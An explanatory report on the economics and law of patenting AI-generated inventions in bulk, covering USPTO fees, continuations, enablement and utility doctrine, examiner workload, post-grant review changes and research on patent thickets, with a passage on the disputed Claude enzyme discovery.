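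An AI developer doesn't need to be an inventor to profit from its customers' inventions, because it can ask for a share in the contract. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, predicted new business models for sharing in the value AI creates in fields such as drug discovery. They included licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and prices tied to results. She was forecasting future deals, and OpenAI's standard terms gave it no such share. But a drug company might well agree to pay a royalty on a successful medicine in exchange for a better model or a lower price up front. How much a developer can demand will depend on whether the customer can get an equally good model elsewhere.

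### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

AI developers can also do the research themselves, and may then compete with their own customers. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced the discovery of an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). The system, which the company calls ART, has a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats that resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

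Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes a 21-hour search by about 950 copies of Claude. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them for the scientists. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme in ART. Anthropic presents the repeats and a partner gene beside the enzyme as the new part.

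Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one. They had published nothing, but had shared findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), a blog's summary of the press coverage, quotes his concern that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. By October, according to Recul, Mestre said he could not show this and was not accusing the company of deliberately taking his work. He thought it more plausible that existing knowledge and human direction had contributed more to the search than Anthropic's account implied.

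Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Outsiders can't easily check the first two statements. But independent discovery is quite plausible, because the agents were reading raw DNA sequences, where a close reader can see the repeats. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes who was not involved, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". If he is right, Claude could have found ART without a leak from Copenhagen, but Anthropic also has a weaker claim to have been first.

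Mestre's four years of work would count for very little under patent law. Drafts in a private account are not public, so they are not prior art and could not block an application by Anthropic. The announcement, however, is prior art against any application his team files afterwards. He could avoid this in the United States if he proved that Anthropic had obtained the invention from him, but it is unclear how a court would treat an idea that reached a company only through training a model.

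There is no public sign that Anthropic has sought a patent. Bot Mutiny's account doesn't mention one, but an application filed just before the announcement would normally stay confidential until about March 2028. Anthropic would also have had little to claim in September. Natural DNA can't be patented in the United States, even after it has been isolated. An applicant also has to state a credible use, and Anthropic's scientists don't know what ART does for the virus and have not shown that its enzyme is active. If ART ever becomes valuable, the important patents will probably cover an engineered tool made from it, as happened with CRISPR. Whoever builds that tool first will have the best chance of getting them.

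If Anthropic does apply for a patent, its publicity could help a challenger. The company wrote that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites session transcripts as evidence that Claude itself recognized the unusual repeats. The six human authors directed the later analysis, and human scientists did all the laboratory work, so Anthropic's staff would have a much stronger claim to any use that came from that later work. A company that cared mainly about patents would have had good reason to describe the whole search as its scientists' work with a software tool.

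## How could a developer cover a field with machine-written patents, and what stands in the way?

A company that wanted to patent the results of an automated search would have its AI system propose thousands of inventions, then file a provisional application describing each one. Over the next twelve months it would find out which were valuable and file full applications on those. For years afterwards it could add new claims as the market developed, and it could license the patents, sell them or sue infringers. US law allows each of these steps, and the early ones are very cheap. Getting patents that survive a serious challenge is harder, because the inventions have to work.

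### A filing date for $16

Villasenor noticed that the USPTO's fees make it cheaper to split a long description across several provisional applications than to file it as one. In April 2024 a small company paid $120 for a provisional application of up to 100 sheets and $168 for every further 50 sheets. One application of 200 sheets cost $456, while two applications of 100 sheets cost $240 together. A large company paid $1,140 for the single application or $600 for the two.

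The fees have risen since then, but the incentive is the same. Under the USPTO's *Current fee schedule*, a large company pays $325 for a provisional application and $450 for every 50 sheets beyond the first 100. Suppose the AI system from the battery example writes five pages on each of its 10,000 electrolyte additives, or 50,000 pages. Filing them as a single provisional application would cost about $449,000. Filing them as 500 applications of 100 pages each would cost $162,500, or about $16 per additive.

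For this money, the company gets a filing date for everything it described. It can base one full application on several provisional ones, or several full applications on the same provisional one, so it doesn't need to know in advance which ideas belong together. The USPTO does not publish provisional applications that never lead to a full one, so rivals don't learn which ideas the company dropped, and those ideas don't become prior art. The company can file the unused descriptions again a year later, but it then gets a later filing date.

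### The price of 10,000 patents

Full applications cost far more. The table shows the official fees a large company would pay to patent all 10,000 additives and keep every patent for its full term. The figures are for short applications with no more than twenty claims, filed electronically, and exclude charges for delays or repeated rounds of examination.

| Stage | Fee per patent | 10,000 patents |
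|---|---|---|
| Filing, search and examination | $2,000 | $20.0 million |
| Issue | $1,290 | $12.9 million |
| Maintenance, 3.5 years after grant | $2,150 | $21.5 million |
| Maintenance, 7.5 years after grant | $4,040 | $40.4 million |
| Maintenance, 11.5 years after grant | $8,280 | $82.8 million |
| Total | $17,760 | $177.6 million |

Without AI, drafting would be the largest expense before grant. At the 2021 median prices that Villasenor cites, lawyers would charge $95 million to prepare 10,000 simple applications and answer one round of objections to each. Fees would bring the total at grant to about $128 million. If this legal work were free, the total would fall by about three quarters, to $33 million. Over the patents' full term, the total would fall by only about a third, from $273 million to $178 million, because better software wouldn't reduce maintenance fees.

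Drafting will still cost something, because a lawyer who signs an application certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into what it states. If lawyers spent two hours on each of 10,000 applications at $500 an hour, the review would cost $10 million and occupy ten lawyers for a year.

More than 80% of the official fees fall due after grant, and the owner can decide each time one is due whether the patent is still worth keeping. The company could hold all 10,000 patents for the first seven and a half years after grant for $54 million, then keep only the best 500 to the end for another $6 million. A more selective company could file full applications on only 500 additives. That would cost $1.6 million up to grant, which many start-ups could afford, and a start-up that qualifies as a small entity would pay less than half of that.

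The company could also save money by putting several related additives into one application, but an examiner who considers them separate inventions can make the company split the application.

Foreign patents would add a lot to the bill. An international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty costs an American company roughly $2,300 to $4,100 in fees, depending on which patent office does the search, or $23 million to $41 million for 10,000 additives. To get actual patents, the company must then pay each country's own fees, hire local representatives and often supply a translation, typically within 30 months of the first filing. AI makes only the translations cheaper. A company would probably choose a few hundred additives to patent in Europe and China and leave the others unprotected there.

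### Claims written years later

A continuation is a patent application that reuses an earlier application's description and filing date but makes new claims. The owner has to file it while a related application is still pending, and the old description must support the new claims.

Suppose the company's 2027 application describes an additive that its patents never claim, and in 2031 a rival launches a battery containing it. If a related application is still pending, the company can write a claim that fits the rival's battery and still rely on the 2027 date. American courts have long allowed applicants to draft claims with a competitor's product in mind. Villasenor thinks buyers of a machine-written portfolio might value this option more than almost anything else in it. Automated drafting makes continuations more useful because an AI system can fill a specification with material for future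 claims at almost no cost.

The USPTO now charges extra for late continuations. One filed more than six years after the original application costs $2,700 on top of the usual $2,000, and after nine years the surcharge is $4,000. These fees are trivial for one valuable family of patents, but filing one late continuation for each of the 10,000 additives would cost the company at least $47 million. Each new patent would also expire at about the same time as the original one, so a company that waits too long has little time left to enforce it.

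### Selling or suing

A company could profit from this without making batteries. Villasenor describes a firm that files provisional applications in bulk and immediately offers them to manufacturers, who have less than a year to turn them into full applications. At first the firm can press buyers to act quickly and hint that a competitor might buy instead. After several months the firm is the one under pressure, because any application it hasn't sold loses all its value on the anniversary of filing. The firm could instead pick the best ideas itself, file full applications and sell those at a higher price, or wait to sell until the patents are granted.

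A patent suit that reaches trial commonly costs each side millions of dollars. An owner of 10,000 patents can't sue over all of them, so it would choose the handful that best fit the rival's product. This limits how much a huge portfolio helps in any single lawsuit, but before a suit is filed, the rival doesn't know which patents it will face.

Litigation costs deter poorly funded owners less than they used to. Korok Ray and colleagues at Texas A&M University studied outside investors who pay for a suit in return for a share of the winnings. Such investors backed about a quarter of American patent suits in 2025, up from about 6% in 2010–2012, according to a summary of the study in Unified Patents' *Reports*. Unified Patents, which supplied the data, is a business that challenges patents and campaigns against this kind of funding. The figures count only identified funding, so part of the rise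 may come from better disclosure.

### Did anyone invent the additives?

Requiring a human inventor causes a problem for bulk filing. Villasenor imagines a person who uses AI to file 500 provisional applications of 100 sheets each, and eleven months later bases a full application on ten of them. He argues that this person can't credibly claim to have had that invention in mind when filing the provisional applications. The full application should then lose the earlier filing date.

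The company would often get away with it, because examiners normally check a provisional application only when they find a publication or rival filing dated between it and the full application. If nobody else worked on the additive during those months, the earlier date makes no difference, so the examiner has no reason to check it.

The company could also pay chemists to read every description first. Twenty chemists, each reading fifty a day, would get through all 10,000 additives in two weeks. If courts decide that understanding a machine's idea counts as conceiving it, the conception requirement would add little to the cost of automated patenting.

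The law also requires a written description, which must show that the inventors had the claimed invention when they applied. A court applied this rule strictly in *In re Ruschig* (1967). The applicants had described a very large class of chemicals by a general formula and later tried to claim one member of it. The court refused the claim because nothing in the description would lead a reader to that particular compound.

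An AI system can avoid this problem by naming every additive and giving each its own page. The rule is a greater obstacle to a company that later combines ideas from different provisional applications. If one describes an additive and another describes a solvent, the company can't assume that it described the mixture. Villasenor also points out that the statute requires "full, clear, concise, and exact" terms, and doubts that a few documents picked from hundreds of machine-written ones will often meet that standard.

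### *Amgen v. Sanofi* and the narrow patent

In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court made very broad patent claims harder to defend. Amgen sells an antibody that lowers cholesterol by attaching to a protein called PCSK9 and blocking its effect. Its patents claimed every antibody that binds to particular spots on the protein and blocks it, possibly millions of them. Amgen had disclosed the structures of 26 and two methods for finding others, both of which amounted to making candidates and testing whether they worked.

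The justices unanimously held that the patents did not enable what they claimed. They relied on the 1895 light bulb case to reason that the more inventors claim, the more they must enable. They considered Amgen's methods little more than research assignments. They added that an inventor need not describe every member of a class, and that a few examples can be enough if the patent also identifies a general quality that makes the members work.

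After this decision, one patent claiming every additive that forms a protective film on a battery's electrode would probably fail. Ten thousand patents that each claim one molecule and explain how to make it are much safer. Amgen's loss therefore hurts companies that want one broad claim more than those that can file thousands of narrow ones, which AI has made affordable.

A rival may escape a narrow patent's claim by changing a few atoms, so the owner would have to patent those variants too. There are so many possible chemical variants that even 10,000 patents might cover only a small part of the useful ones.

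A company might also try to use AI to save the broad claim. It could test several thousand additives, train a model to predict which others would work, and put the model in the patent as the general quality that the justices asked for. No court has ruled on this. The argument has some chance, because a skilled person who could run the model and get reliable answers would need much less experimentation than readers of Amgen's patent did. But the same tools could make the additives more obvious.

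### Somebody has to test them

US law allows a patent application to include experiments that nobody has run, as long as the text doesn't present them as real results. Examiners have no laboratories and generally accept a stated use unless they have a reason to doubt it. An AI system can therefore write a plausible application for an additive that doesn't work.

Such a patent may fail in court, even if the additive later turns out to work. In 1986 a doctor, Bonnie Davis, applied for a patent on treating Alzheimer's disease with a known drug, galantamine. Her application was barely more than a page long and contained no test results for this use. Galantamine became an approved treatment, but the Federal Circuit held the patent invalid in 2009 after generic drug makers challenged it. The judges thought the application only stated a hypothesis and proposed testing it.

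Galantamine is a harder case than most because it is difficult to predict whether a drug will help the brain. A court might accept less evidence for a battery additive if similar molecules were already known to work, or if simulations were reliable enough to convince a skilled person.

A company that wants dependable patents will still test the additives it cares about. If making and testing one additive cost $5,000, doing so for all 10,000 would cost $50 million, more than the official fees up to grant. Robotic laboratories like the one Ginkgo connected to GPT-5 should lower that cost, but measuring whether a battery lasts longer can take months of charging and discharging. The company can secure a date with a provisional filing and run the tests in the following twelve months. It may lose that date, though, if the claim depends on results it got only after filing.

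Testing is probably the largest cost of a patent portfolio that would hold up in court. A company that only wants to scare off competitors can skip much of it, because rivals can't tell from the patent alone what other tests the owner has run. Freilich and Rai's study of AI drug companies shows that owners can get patents on molecules while reporting very little testing.

### The rush for gene fragments

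The 1990s patent applications on gene fragments known as expressed sequence tags (ESTs) are the best precedent for a wave of machine-driven filing. In 1991 the US National Institutes of Health applied for patents on several hundred ESTs that Craig Venter's laboratory had sequenced, and it soon added thousands more. It gave up in 1994 after the USPTO rejected the claims, but private companies continued to file.

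The USPTO reacted slowly. In 1996 it normally limited each application to ten sequences, which kept the work manageable but did not settle whether the fragments deserved patents. In 1998 it granted the company Incyte a patent covering 44 fragments. It issued stricter guidelines on usefulness in 2001, and the Federal Circuit endorsed its approach in *In re Fisher* (2005), fourteen years after the first applications.

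In *Fisher*, researchers at Monsanto claimed five fragments of maize DNA and listed seven uses for them, such as locating genes on the maize genome and measuring how active a gene was. The court observed that any fragment of maize DNA could serve these purposes, and that nobody knew what the genes these five came from did. It required a specific and substantial use, meaning one that is particular to the claimed invention and benefits the public in its current form, not just as a possible starting point for further research.

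This would stop a company from patenting 10,000 molecules with no known function. It would do much less against the additives, because making a battery last longer is a real benefit and an AI system can propose a particular effect for each molecule. Sequencing machines in the 1990s produced structures without functions, but current AI can also supply a believable function. A challenger would have to show that the proposed function is wrong or unproven, which takes experiments.

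The judges also declined to consider the number of patents. The government and others had warned that patents on so many fragments would hold back research, but the court said Congress should deal with such concerns. A company with 10,000 additives that each met the legal requirements could expect a court to answer such objections the same way.

### Examiners under pressure

The US patent office already struggles with its workload, and a large batch of machine-written applications would add to it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 8,944 patent examiners in September 2024 and about 527,000 new applications in the preceding year. That is about 59 applications per examiner, so 10,000 additive applications would occupy about 170 examiners for a year. The agency could absorb one such project, but fifty companies filing that many would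 nearly double its intake.

In focus groups for GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025), nearly 50 examiners said they put the number of applications they finished ahead of the thoroughness of their reviews. An examiner could receive a passing score for quality even if every piece of work a supervisor checked contained an error. USPTO figures for fiscal year 2023 indicate that 84% of patents met all four of the main legal requirements, which means about one in six failed at least one.

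At that rate, 1,600 of 10,000 machine-written patents would be bad. Even perfect examination would leave the other 8,400 in place, because they would have been properly granted. The rate for machine-written patents could be lower, because AI drafts have fewer careless errors, or higher, because they may describe things that nobody has tried.

The backlog of applications awaiting a first decision reached about 838,000 in January 2025. The USPTO responded by giving examiners more applications to review, cutting their training and expanding their use of AI search tools. By April 2026 the backlog was down to about 777,000, and the USPTO (2026) announced that it was issuing first decisions faster than new applications arrived, for the first time in nearly a decade. Squires had set a target of about 688,000 for the end of September, but the backlog was still about 756,000 in August.

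According to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, the agency is unlikely to reach its longer-term goal of fewer than 599,000 before 2031 unless attrition falls. Examiners are leaving at 7.6% a year, up from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020. Applicants also wait 11% longer for a final decision than they did in January 2025. The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that the heavier workload might be driving examiners away.

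Delay at the patent office doesn't clearly hurt a company that files in bulk. The company can't sue until it has a patent, but until then its rivals must plan around claims whose final wording nobody knows. If the USPTO takes more than 14 months to send its first response, the law normally adds the extra time to the patent's term. In February 2026 the average wait for that response was 22.2 months, which would add about eight months to a typical patent.

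The agency could run short of money, because it is funded by fees and sets the early ones below the cost of examination. Maintenance fees on successful patents make up the difference. If a company patented 10,000 additives and let most of the patents lapse, the agency would have subsidized their examination.

AI may relieve some of this pressure. *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reports that Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, argued in October 2026 that giving examiners AI agents could shorten review to one year. The agents should be good at searching for prior art and spotting when 300 applications describe nearly the same molecule, but they can't tell from the text whether an additive works in a real battery. If the agents mainly make examination faster, a company filing in bulk will get its patents sooner.

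### Challenging patents after they are granted

Congress created a cheaper alternative to court for removing bad patents. Since 2012, anyone other than the owner has been able to ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a panel of specialist judges at the USPTO, to cancel a patent's claims through inter partes review. The challenger must only show that a claim is more likely than not invalid, while a court requires clear and convincing evidence.

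Even this route is expensive compared with getting a patent. The official fees for a complete review of up to 20 claims are $51,875, almost sixteen times what the owner paid in fees to have the patent granted. A battery maker that wanted to get 500 additive patents cancelled would pay $26 million in fees, compared with the owner's $1.6 million, plus lawyers' charges for each case. AI could reduce the legal work on both sides, but it doesn't change the ratio between the official fees.

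In 2025 the USPTO also made reviews much harder to obtain. It began rejecting many petitions at its discretion, without considering whether the patent was valid. One reason it gave was that owners may have "settled expectations" about patents more than six years old, according to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2025). In October 2025 Squires, the agency's director, began deciding himself whether each review should go ahead. The USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026) show that the agency accepted 68% of petitions in fiscal year 2024, 50% in 2025 and 38% in the first nine months of 2026.

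In those nine months, the agency rejected 60% of petitions at the discretionary stage. Many of these were probably good, since 75% of the decisions that went on to the merits or other grounds favored the challenger. Chemical patents fared less well than most, with reviews beginning in about half of cases.

The restrictions have since loosened a little. Squires and Duffy (2026), in *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB*, gave decisions on petitions' merits back to the judges, starting November 16, 2026, although Squires can still reject petitions at his discretion. He did so in 15% of cases in September 2026, down from about 60% in June 2025. But challengers filed only 106 petitions with the board in the third quarter of 2026, 70% fewer than a year earlier, according to Unified Patents.

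In October 2025, the agency proposed a stricter rule that would limit reviews to claims that nobody had yet challenged in litigation, or where the earlier case had ended at an early stage (JD Supra, *2025 Post-Grant Annual Report*). The rule was still not final a year later. *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* (McDermott, 2026) describes one group's efforts to get it finalized sooner.

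Patent owners have a serious argument for such limits. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), a presentation by an advocacy group for stronger patents, cites a USPTO study in which 54% of petitions were one of several against the same patent. A small company can win one review and then have to pay for the next, while its large competitor keeps selling the copied product. This argument fits an inventor with one patent much better than an owner of 10,000, who is hardly hurt by losing a few, but the rules treat both alike.

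The six-year principle could be especially useful to a bulk filer. Rivals have little reason to spend money challenging thousands of patents that nobody is enforcing. If the owner waits until the patents are more than six years old before suing, it can argue that a review would come too late. Holding all 10,000 patents until then would cost $54 million.

Challengers also can't use inter partes review against the defects that are most likely in machine-written patents. They can argue only that earlier patents and publications make a claim old or obvious, not that an additive doesn't work or that the patent fails to teach how to make it. Post-grant review allows those arguments, but only in the first nine months after grant. Challengers filed just 40 petitions for it between October 2025 and June 2026.

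Many challengers have switched to ex parte reexamination, in which examiners reconsider a patent based on prior art that someone submits. The full official fee is $13,545. The law firm Manatt's *The PTAB Shake-Up One Year Later* cautions that this procedure lacks many of the features of a review. The challenger usually has no further say once the examiners accept the request.

It also has little spare capacity. Unified Patents found that 52 examiners handled these cases in the third quarter of 2026 and closed 166, leaving 1,354 open. At that pace, the whole unit would take nine months to clear 500 additive patents and fifteen years to clear 10,000.

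The title of Sterne Kessler's *Why IPR Slowdown Has Not Led to More Patent Litigation* suggests that owners have so far not responded to the weaker reviews with a flood of lawsuits. New patent suits did rise by 16% in the third quarter of 2026, but one campaign over firearm patents accounted for 99 of the 1,166 cases. A battery maker sued over five additives can still contest all five in court, on every ground, but contesting the rest of the portfolio this way would cost 2,000 times as much.

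## Do dense, overlapping patents keep rivals out?

Dense patents have kept some competitors out of some markets. The evidence is strongest for software, electronics and medical devices, where one product uses many patented parts, and for small companies that face large patent owners. Economists have found much less harm in drugs and chemicals. All of this research concerns patents from before AI could write them, and most of it covers fields with many patent owners. It is therefore an imperfect guide to what would happen if a single company covered a field with its own patents.

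### One owner or many

A patent thicket raises prices partly because each patent owner ignores how its royalty affects the others. The French mathematician Cournot described the problem in 1838 using the example of brass, which is made from copper and zinc. If one monopolist sells the copper and another sells the zinc, brass costs more than if a single monopolist sold both, and the two sellers together earn less. *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (Shapiro, 2001) applied this reasoning to patents.

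Suppose a battery pack costs $40 to make, and competing manufacturers sell it for that cost plus any royalties. At $40 they would sell 60 million packs a year, and each dollar added to the price would cut annual sales by a million. The table shows what happens if every pack needs a licence from one, two or five patent owners, and each owner picks the royalty that earns it the most, given what the others charge.

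| Patent owners | Royalty to each | Price of a pack | Packs sold | Owners' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $70 | 30 million | $900 million |
| 2 | $20 | $80 | 20 million | $800 million |
| 5 | $10 | $90 | 10 million | $500 million |

A single owner stops at $30 because raising the royalty further would lose it more from falling sales than it gained. With five owners, each keeps all of any extra dollar it charges but bears only a fifth of the royalties lost when sales fall. All five therefore charge too much, and they earn less than they would if they all charged less.

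In Shapiro's general formula, the markup as a share of the price equals the number of owners divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. He summarizes this as N owners producing N times the monopoly markup, which is exactly true only if buyers are equally sensitive at every price. In the battery example, buyers become more sensitive as the price rises, so five owners add $50 to the price, while one would add $30.

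Patent owners can avoid blocking each other by licensing their patents together as a package, known as a patent pool. American aircraft makers formed one in 1917, after Franklin D. Roosevelt, then Assistant Secretary of the Navy, pressed them to do so. Until then, the companies that controlled the Wright and Curtiss patents could block each other while the country needed planes for the war.

When every product has to combine a field's patents, battery makers should prefer one company that owns them all to five that divide them up. But most of the 10,000 electrolyte additives are alternatives to one another. If ten companies each owned a thousand of them, a battery maker that needed only one additive could make the owners compete and get a low royalty. If one company owned them all, the battery maker would have no one else to license from. Shapiro therefore favors joint licensing for patents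 that a product must combine, but not for patents that can replace each other.

A single owner can also refuse to license at all, which US law normally allows. An owner that makes batteries itself may earn more by keeping its rivals out than by collecting royalties from them.

### Finding out too late

A patent is much more dangerous to a manufacturer that discovers it after building a factory. Suppose a battery maker could have switched to an unpatented additive for $100,000 while designing its battery. It would then have paid no more than $100,000 for a licence. Two years later, it has built the production line and its customers have approved the battery, so switching would cost $50 million. A patent owner who can get a court to stop production can now ask for almost $50 million, although the invention is no more useful than before.

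Shapiro calls this hold-up and considers it harder to solve than high combined royalties, because companies can't negotiate over patents they don't know about. It gets worse because new applications are secret and applicants can write continuation claims years later. A company that filed on thousands of additives would have many chances to surprise a rival, even if it never planned to.

The danger has eased somewhat since Shapiro wrote. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court ended the practice by which courts almost automatically ordered infringers to stop. Patent owners that don't sell a competing product now often have to accept money instead, but an owner that makes batteries still has a good chance of stopping a rival's production.

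### When the two sides can't agree on a price

Even a powerful patent owner has a reason to let others build on its invention if they pay. Blocking happens when the two sides fail to agree. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) uses a small model to show how easily this can occur.

Suppose two companies could each use a patented additive to develop a fast-charging battery. Development would cost each company $60 million. The battery will be worth either $110 million or $80 million, and the companies know which, but the additive's owner doesn't. Only one company can get the patent on the new battery, so if both develop it, each has an even chance of getting the patent and will lose money on average.

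The owner licenses one developer and makes a single offer. It can ask for $50 million, which the developer accepts only if the battery is worth $110 million, or for $20 million, which the developer accepts in either case. If the owner thinks both values are equally likely, it asks for $50 million, because that brings in $25 million on average instead of $20 million. Half the time, the developer refuses and nobody develops the battery. Without the patent, each company would sometimes hold back for fear of duplicating the other's work, but at least one would go ahead about 87% of the time.

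The result changes if the owner thinks the battery has only a 30% chance of being worth $110 million. The owner now does better by asking for $20 million, so somebody always develops the battery. Without the patent, somebody would develop it only about 82% of the time. The patent helps here because the owner picks one developer, which then doesn't have to worry about a race.

Patents can therefore block later inventions, encourage them or make no difference, depending mostly on how well the parties can bargain. Small changes in the assumptions reverse the theory's conclusion, so studies of actual markets matter more.

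### Why chip makers stockpiled patents

Research managers at American semiconductor companies said in surveys in 1983 and 1994 that patents were among the least effective ways to profit from their research. Yet the industry doubled the number of patents it obtained per dollar of research between 1982 and 1992. Hall and Ziedonis interviewed people at seven companies and analysed the patents of 95 companies to find out why (*The patent paradox revisited*, 2001).

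The managers pointed to two sets of lawsuits. Polaroid's patent suit forced Kodak to stop selling instant cameras in 1986 and eventually to pay almost $1 billion in damages. Texas Instruments successfully sued foreign chip makers in 1985 and 1986, then began charging other companies higher royalties. By the mid-1990s, a chip factory cost more than $1 billion, and losing a week's production could cost millions. Manufacturers wanted their own patents so they could threaten to use them against anyone who sued.

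They got many of these patents from inventions they already had. One manufacturer increased its filings from about 100 in 1993 to more than 650 in 1996 while its research budget stayed fairly stable. Several people told Hall and Ziedonis that patents were so hard to value that some negotiators just counted them. If that is still common, a company that can produce patents cheaply has an advantage in negotiations.

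Established manufacturers mostly protected themselves by signing cross-licences, in which each company lets the other use its patents. A newcomer with no patents to trade had to pay for licences. One executive estimated that a new manufacturer would have to spend $100 million to $200 million on licences for basic methods, and would learn nothing useful from the companies it paid.

But stronger patents also seem to have helped new companies that designed chips and hired others to make them. These companies entered in large numbers after the mid-1980s, and they told Hall and Ziedonis that they needed patents to attract investors. Contract factories and a more standardized way of making chips helped them too, so patents were probably only part of the reason so many entered.

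Parchomovsky and Wagner (2005) argue more generally in *Patent Portfolios* that a collection of related patents is worth more than the total value of the individual patents. A rival can examine one patent and design around it, but can't confidently do so for thousands. Choi and Gerlach (2017) model this situation in *A Theory of Patent Portfolios*, where no company can be sure that its new product avoids everyone else's patents.

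In one model, a company that enlarges its patent portfolio makes its rivals less willing to innovate, but doesn't necessarily innovate more itself. A battery maker deciding whether to spend $60 million on a new product has to account for the royalties and legal costs it expects, which grow with the number of patents it might infringe. A rival's portfolio can therefore affect the decision before anyone has tested the patents in court.

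Choi and Gerlach also find that two companies may not sue each other if they don't compete too closely and their portfolios are either both weak or both strong and similar in size. The situation is much less stable when one company has thousands of patents and the other has none. The company with the larger portfolio also has more to gain from adding to it, so an early lead could grow.

### Fewer newcomers in crowded fields

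The most direct evidence that patent thickets deter newcomers comes from software. In *Entry and Patenting in the Software Industry*, Cockburn and MacGarvie (2010) studied 27 product markets from 1990 to 2004, which had an average of 156 active companies and 2,384 relevant patents each. After adjusting for demand, competition, patent quality and lasting differences between markets, they found that a 10% increase in the number of patents was associated with a 3–8% fall in the rate at which new companies entered.

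Comparing markets that have many patents with those that have few can be misleading, because a promising market attracts both patents and newcomers. Cockburn and MacGarvie partly got around this by using changes in the law. In 1996 and 1998, American authorities made it clearer that inventors could patent certain kinds of software. Existing patents in the affected markets immediately became easier to enforce, though the technology behind them had not changed. The link between patents and low entry then became stronger, as one would expect if the patents were keeping companies out.

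Companies that had applied for their own patents in a market were two to three times as likely to enter it. Some of them may simply have had better products, but patents also give a newcomer something to bargain with. Existing patents most strongly deterred companies with no experience in other software markets. Cockburn and MacGarvie (2007), in *Patents, Thickets, and the Financing of Early-Stage Firms*, also found that start-ups in markets more crowded with patents waited longer for their first venture capital.

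In a broader British study, *Technology Entry in the Presence of Patent Thickets*, Hall, Helmers and von Graevenitz (2015) followed about 20,000 companies across 34 fields from 2002 to 2009. They measured a thicket's density by counting trios of companies in which each had patents that hindered the other two. Companies were 20% less likely to apply for their first patent in a field where these trios were one standard deviation more common, a typical gap between fields. A 20% fall from the average chance of about 1.5% would bring it to 1.2%.

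Hall and colleagues found that fields with denser patent thickets attracted fewer newcomers than fields with similar scientific growth and a similar number of links between inventions. They measured growth and links separately because some economists think thickets are only a side effect of rapid progress. Fast-moving and complicated fields did attract more newcomers, but the pattern held after accounting for both factors. It was about as strong for large companies as for small ones.

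The British result measures entry by a company's first patent application in a field rather than its first product. So a battery maker that started selling without patenting anything would not count as a newcomer, even if it took a third of the market.

### What happens when a court removes a patent

Ideally, researchers would remove patents at random and see what other companies did next. The Federal Circuit unintentionally comes close to doing this. A computer assigns three judges to each case, and the share of cases in which a judge votes to invalidate the patent ranges from 24% to 76%, depending on the judge. Whether a patent survives therefore depends partly on which judges are assigned.

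Galasso and Schankerman used this lottery to study 1,357 decisions between 1983 and 2008. They measured later innovation by counting new patents that cited the disputed one, since applicants must cite a patent even after a court has invalidated it. Invalidation increased these citations by about 50% on average over the next five years. The increase appeared only after two years, which fits companies starting new projects better than an immediate response to publicity from the court case.

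The effect varied widely around this average, depending on the field. Losing a patent increased later citations by an estimated 320% in medical instruments and biotechnology, 203% in electronics and 178% in computers and communications. It had no clear effect in drugs, other chemicals or mechanical technology. For medical instruments and drugs, Galasso and Schankerman could also count new products, and they found the same pattern. They found no sign that the many cases brought by generic manufacturers, which mainly copy existing medicines, made drug cases unusual.

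Nearly all of the benefit went to small companies after a court struck down a large company's patent. In those cases, citations by small companies rose by about 520%, though that estimate is very imprecise and the true increase could plausibly be as low as 50%. Most other combinations of large and small companies showed no significant effect. Large companies can usually trade patents with each other, but a start-up that needs a licence from one of them often has nothing to offer in return.

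These results don't imply that small companies would be better off without patents. *Patent rights, innovation, and firm exit* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2018) used the same random assignment of judges to study owners whose patents were invalidated. These owners cut their patenting by 50% on average over the next five years. The effect was large for small and medium-sized companies, especially those facing many large competitors, but not significant for large companies.

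Patents that reach the Federal Circuit are also unusual. Only about one in 2,000 did so in the 1980s and 1990s, and these were more valuable than most. Even among them, Galasso and Schankerman detected no blocking for most patents. A typical machine-written patent on an untested additive may, by itself, have less effect than the patents they studied.

### Human genes and the Bell patents

Research on genes shows that a right's effect on later innovation can depend heavily on its form. Around 2000, the company Celera sequenced human genes that the public Human Genome Project had not yet reached, and sold access to the data under contracts that restricted its use. The economist Heidi Williams compared these genes with ones the public project had sequenced first and found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development, even though they lasted only a few years. Galasso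 and Schankerman put the reduction at about 20–40% in both her study and an earlier one on patented discoveries that scientists had also published.

Patents on genes seem to have done much less harm. Bhaven Sampat and Williams later compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in applications the USPTO had rejected, and also used differences in how strict examiners were. They found no important average effect on later research or products. A patent makes the information it covers public, while Celera's customers had to sign a contract before they could see its data. University scientists could also often work on a patented gene without objection.

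The Bell telephone company is probably the closest historical parallel to a single company with patents across a huge area of technology. In 1956 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents without royalties. They covered the transistor and many other inventions that had little to do with telephones. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that other companies then built more on Bell's inventions, and that young and small companies accounted for much of the increase.

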